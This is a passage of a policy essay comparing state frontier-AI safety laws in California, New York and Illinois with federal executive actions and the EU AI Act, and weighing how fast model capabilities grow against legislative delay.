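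These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and may not punish employees who disclose serious dangers. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations.

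SB 53 requires each large developer to write its own framework and follow it, but doesn't set a safety standard that models have to meet. A company with a vague framework has therefore promised little. According to the text of the Act in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

New York's RAISE Act became law on 19 December 2025, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). It requires the largest developers to have safety protocols for severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a weapon. The legislature amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, but developers will still have only 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with the 15 days California normally allows. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

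Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It uses the same basic template as the other two laws but adds a yearly audit by an independent third party (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin a year later (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

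California and New York had also considered audits. A July 2025 committee analysis from the California State Assembly describes a version of SB 53 that would have required them from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, but legislators later dropped the requirement. New York removed a similar clause after months of negotiations in which industry had a strong influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The Illinois audits will check whether companies follow their own frameworks, which will make the companies' commitments more credible but no stricter.

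The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), calls the three laws "essentially a national framework". This is a fair description of their reach, because people in any state can read what a developer publishes under California's law, and a developer is unlikely to run a separate safety programme for Illinois. But none of the laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, and states can't control exports or easily test models against classified information.

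### How the state votes divided

Democrats held enough seats in all six chambers to pass these laws alone. Where no party breakdown is available, the vote totals show the minimum number of Republicans who voted yes. For instance, 110 members of the Illinois House voted for SB 315 and only 78 were Democrats, so at least 32 Republicans voted for it.

| Final vote | Result | Democratic seats | Votes needed | Republicans in favour |
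|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Assembly, September 2025 | 59–7 | 60 | 41 | 4 of 20 |
| California Senate, September 2025 | 29–8 | 30 | 21 | Unknown, of 10 |
| New York Assembly, June 2025 | 119–22 | 103 | 76 | At least 16 of 47 |
| New York Senate, June 2025 | 58–1 | 41 | 32 | At least 17 of 22 |
| Illinois Senate, May 2026 | 52–5 | 40 | 30 | At least 12 of 19 |
| Illinois House, May 2026 | 110–0 | 78 | 60 | At least 32 of 40 |

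The Illinois totals come from Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a technology website, and match Crowell & Moring's account of a unanimous House and a nearly unanimous Senate. The New York votes were on the version that legislators later softened, so they show Republican support for a bill at least as strict as the current law.

California's law depended the most on one-party control. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2025) lists the votes by name. Matching the names to parties gives 55 Democrats in favour and none against. Four Republicans voted yes, seven voted no and nine did not vote. Among members who voted, the party gap in support was 64 percentage points, almost the same as in the US Senate's vote on the data-centre power bill.

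An earlier version of SB 53 had far more Republican support. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the California Senate passed it by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025. The chamber had only 30 Democrats, so at least seven Republicans must have voted for it. That version mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. The duties to publish safety plans and report incidents were added in July, and eight senators voted against the bill in September. These duties probably reduced Republican support, though lobbying or a change in the national party's position may have contributed.

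The Illinois law is stricter than California's but had much broader support, so stricter duties don't always lose Republican votes. According to the Daily Herald, amendments answered concerns from Senate Republicans, the AI developer Anthropic and the state's emergency agency by clarifying who could conduct an audit, what it should cover and how to protect trade secrets. Another amendment made clear that private citizens could not sue under the Act, which removed the kind of dispute that had damaged federal privacy bills. Illinois legislators could also see that developers were already operating under California's law.

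Democrats controlled both chambers and the governor's office in all three states, so these votes do not show what would happen where the parties share power. Democratic leaders could schedule votes and send bills to a governor of their own party. Even so, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a tougher bill that the California Senate gave final approval in August 2024 by 29 votes to 9 (Senator Scott Wiener's office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). Party division cannot explain a Democratic governor's veto of a bill from a Democratic legislature.

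Utah is the closest thing to a test of whether a Republican-controlled state will pass a frontier safety law. Doug Fiefia withdrew his 2026 bill on safety plans and incident reports after the White House opposed it, but he plans to reintroduce it. A Utah House committee had passed the bill unopposed, which suggests that Utah Republicans did not object to the idea itself, so the president's opposition looks like the main obstacle. If the bill passes next time, frontier safety laws will be much harder to describe as a project of Democratic states.

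Deadlock in Congress may have encouraged the states to act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that when Newsom signed the bill, he argued that California should shape policy beyond its borders, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", according to the Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Governors like to contrast themselves with Washington, so these statements are weak evidence of their motives. But a strong federal law would have left the states with less to do, and one that overrode state rules might have stopped them from acting altogether.

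### What presidents have done

Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Most of it directed federal agencies on what to study, write or buy. Its main demand on companies was that developers using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model tell the government about the training and share their safety test results. This demand relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it.

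Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, when it was less than 15 months old. Revoking an order takes only a signature, whereas repealing the power-plant rule took 15 months. The AI Safety Institute, which Biden's administration had set up at NIST, survived as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with less emphasis on safety. An office with staff and working relationships with companies seems harder to remove than an order.

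Trump signed Order 14365, which was aimed at state AI laws, on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge them in court, the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered too burdensome, and agencies to use some federal broadband money as leverage over states. The order binds federal officials but does not cancel any state law, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. A future president could revoke the order immediately, but any ruling the task force had won against a state law would stay in force.

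In June 2026 another of Trump's orders set up a voluntary framework for frontier AI developers. On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed what the White House called an Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

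| Measure | Whom it binds | How it can be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 | Federal agencies, and developers that had to report | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Order 14365, 2025 | Federal agencies | A president can revoke it, but court rulings won under it remain |
| Voluntary framework, June 2026 | Federal agencies; developers only if they choose | A president can revoke the order |
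| White House accord, September 2026 | Nobody in law | A company can stop complying, and a president can ignore it |
| The three state laws | Frontier developers | The state can repeal its law, Congress can override it, or a court can strike it down |

Companies once had a legal duty to report to the federal government, but that duty has ended and no comparable one has replaced it. The accord could still change what companies do, particularly if they hire serious auditors, but companies are least likely to keep a voluntary promise when doing so would delay a valuable product. Outside audits are also a central part of the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, and the two parties' politicians now seem to disagree less about whether audits are useful than about whether the law should require them.

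Broad agreement on a law doesn't guarantee that its rules take effect on time, as the EU's AI Act shows. The European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions and support from parties of the left, centre and right. Duties on general-purpose models, including extra ones for the most capable, have applied since August 2025. But in July 2026, before most of the rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring were due to apply, the EU postponed them. According to National Law Review, they will now start in December 2027 and August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months. One reason was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

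### How much can change during one Congress

While federal law on frontier models has stayed the same, the models have not, and the result is drift. One measure of their progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Researchers define the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, developed the measure, mostly using software tasks. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says the horizon is doubling roughly every four months. A Congress lasts 24 months, so it spans six doublings:

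2^(24/4) = 2⁶ = 64

If the best model at the start of a Congress could do tasks that take a person one hour, the best model at its end could do tasks that take 64 hours, or more than a week and a half of full-time work.

This number is very sensitive to the doubling time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which would give a factor of nearly 300 over two years. METR's longer-run figure of about seven months, for 2019 to 2025, would give a factor of only 11. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and the best models reached that level in the spring of 2026. Nobody can therefore use that test to confirm that the trend has continued since then, and the trend could slow before the next Congress ends.

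A model that can do tasks 64 times as long is not 64 times as dangerous. Some long tasks are harmless, such as reorganising a company's accounts, while a short answer about making a pathogen could do great damage. Danger also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards it has and how well potential targets can defend themselves. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses in their software. A model that succeeds half the time on test problems may do much worse in a real organisation, where instructions are unclear and mistakes have consequences.

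The danger might also rise in jumps. Suppose breaking into a certain kind of network takes a skilled person 20 hours. This danger may hardly change as the horizon grows from one hour to 16, but one more doubling, to 32 hours, makes the attack feasible. The factor of 64 shows that the technology a law must address may change greatly between one Congress and the next, but it doesn't measure how far the status quo has moved towards the lax end of the line in the pivot model.

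The state laws can drift too, because they identify frontier models partly by the amount of computing used to train them, and developers are learning to train equally capable models with less. For example, if a model takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today and better methods halve that figure every year, an equally capable model would need only 5 × 10²⁵ operations two years from now, which is half the legal threshold. None of the duties would then apply to its developer unless it had also trained another model above the threshold.

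California's legislators anticipated this. SB 53 states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. It also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the main definitions, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. The department can only advise, so the legislature would have to pass any change.

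### The case for waiting

If the technology changes this fast, a law written today may soon fit it badly. Legislators may choose the wrong threshold, require tests that stop being informative, or require audits before anyone knows how to do them well. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the Illinois bill, arguing that no credible system of independent audits existed yet. Compliance also takes money and staff time that a company might otherwise spend on better safety work.

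Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is the best example of a productive delay, because the state used the time to gather evidence for a later law. In his veto message, he agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected to rules "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then asked a group of experts for advice. SB 53 adopted key elements of their report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

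The same veto also shows a risk for states that wait for federal experts, whose work the next president may redirect. Newsom pointed to the federal AI Safety Institute, which was developing guidance on national security risks, as a source of the evidence California needed. Less than four months later, Trump revoked Biden's order and federal priorities changed.

Waiting for evidence also makes less sense when only the rules themselves can produce it. Developers know much more than legislators about how their models fail, and some will not volunteer information that could embarrass them. A duty to report incidents is useful even if the rest of a law is badly designed, because it gives legislators the facts they need to improve the law. This is a much stronger argument for early disclosure rules than for detailed technical limits on the models.

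A bad early rule does more harm when legislators can't easily correct it. New York amended the RAISE Act within months of its signing because one party controlled the legislature and the governor's office. Congress might leave a badly fitting federal law in place for decades, since a new law would have to get past the same pivots. Deadlock is therefore a reason for Congress to be more cautious than a state about writing technical details into law. But Congress could reduce the risk by writing a law that expires after a few years, or by letting an agency update the thresholds. Developers would still have federal duties in the meantime.

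Congress could also wait to see how the state laws work. By early 2027 California will have a year of incident reports, and New York's duties will have begun. The most useful evidence will take longer, because Illinois does not require developers to undergo audits until 2028. If the time horizon keeps doubling every four months, the models audited in January 2028 will be able to do tasks eight times as long as the models of January 2027 could.
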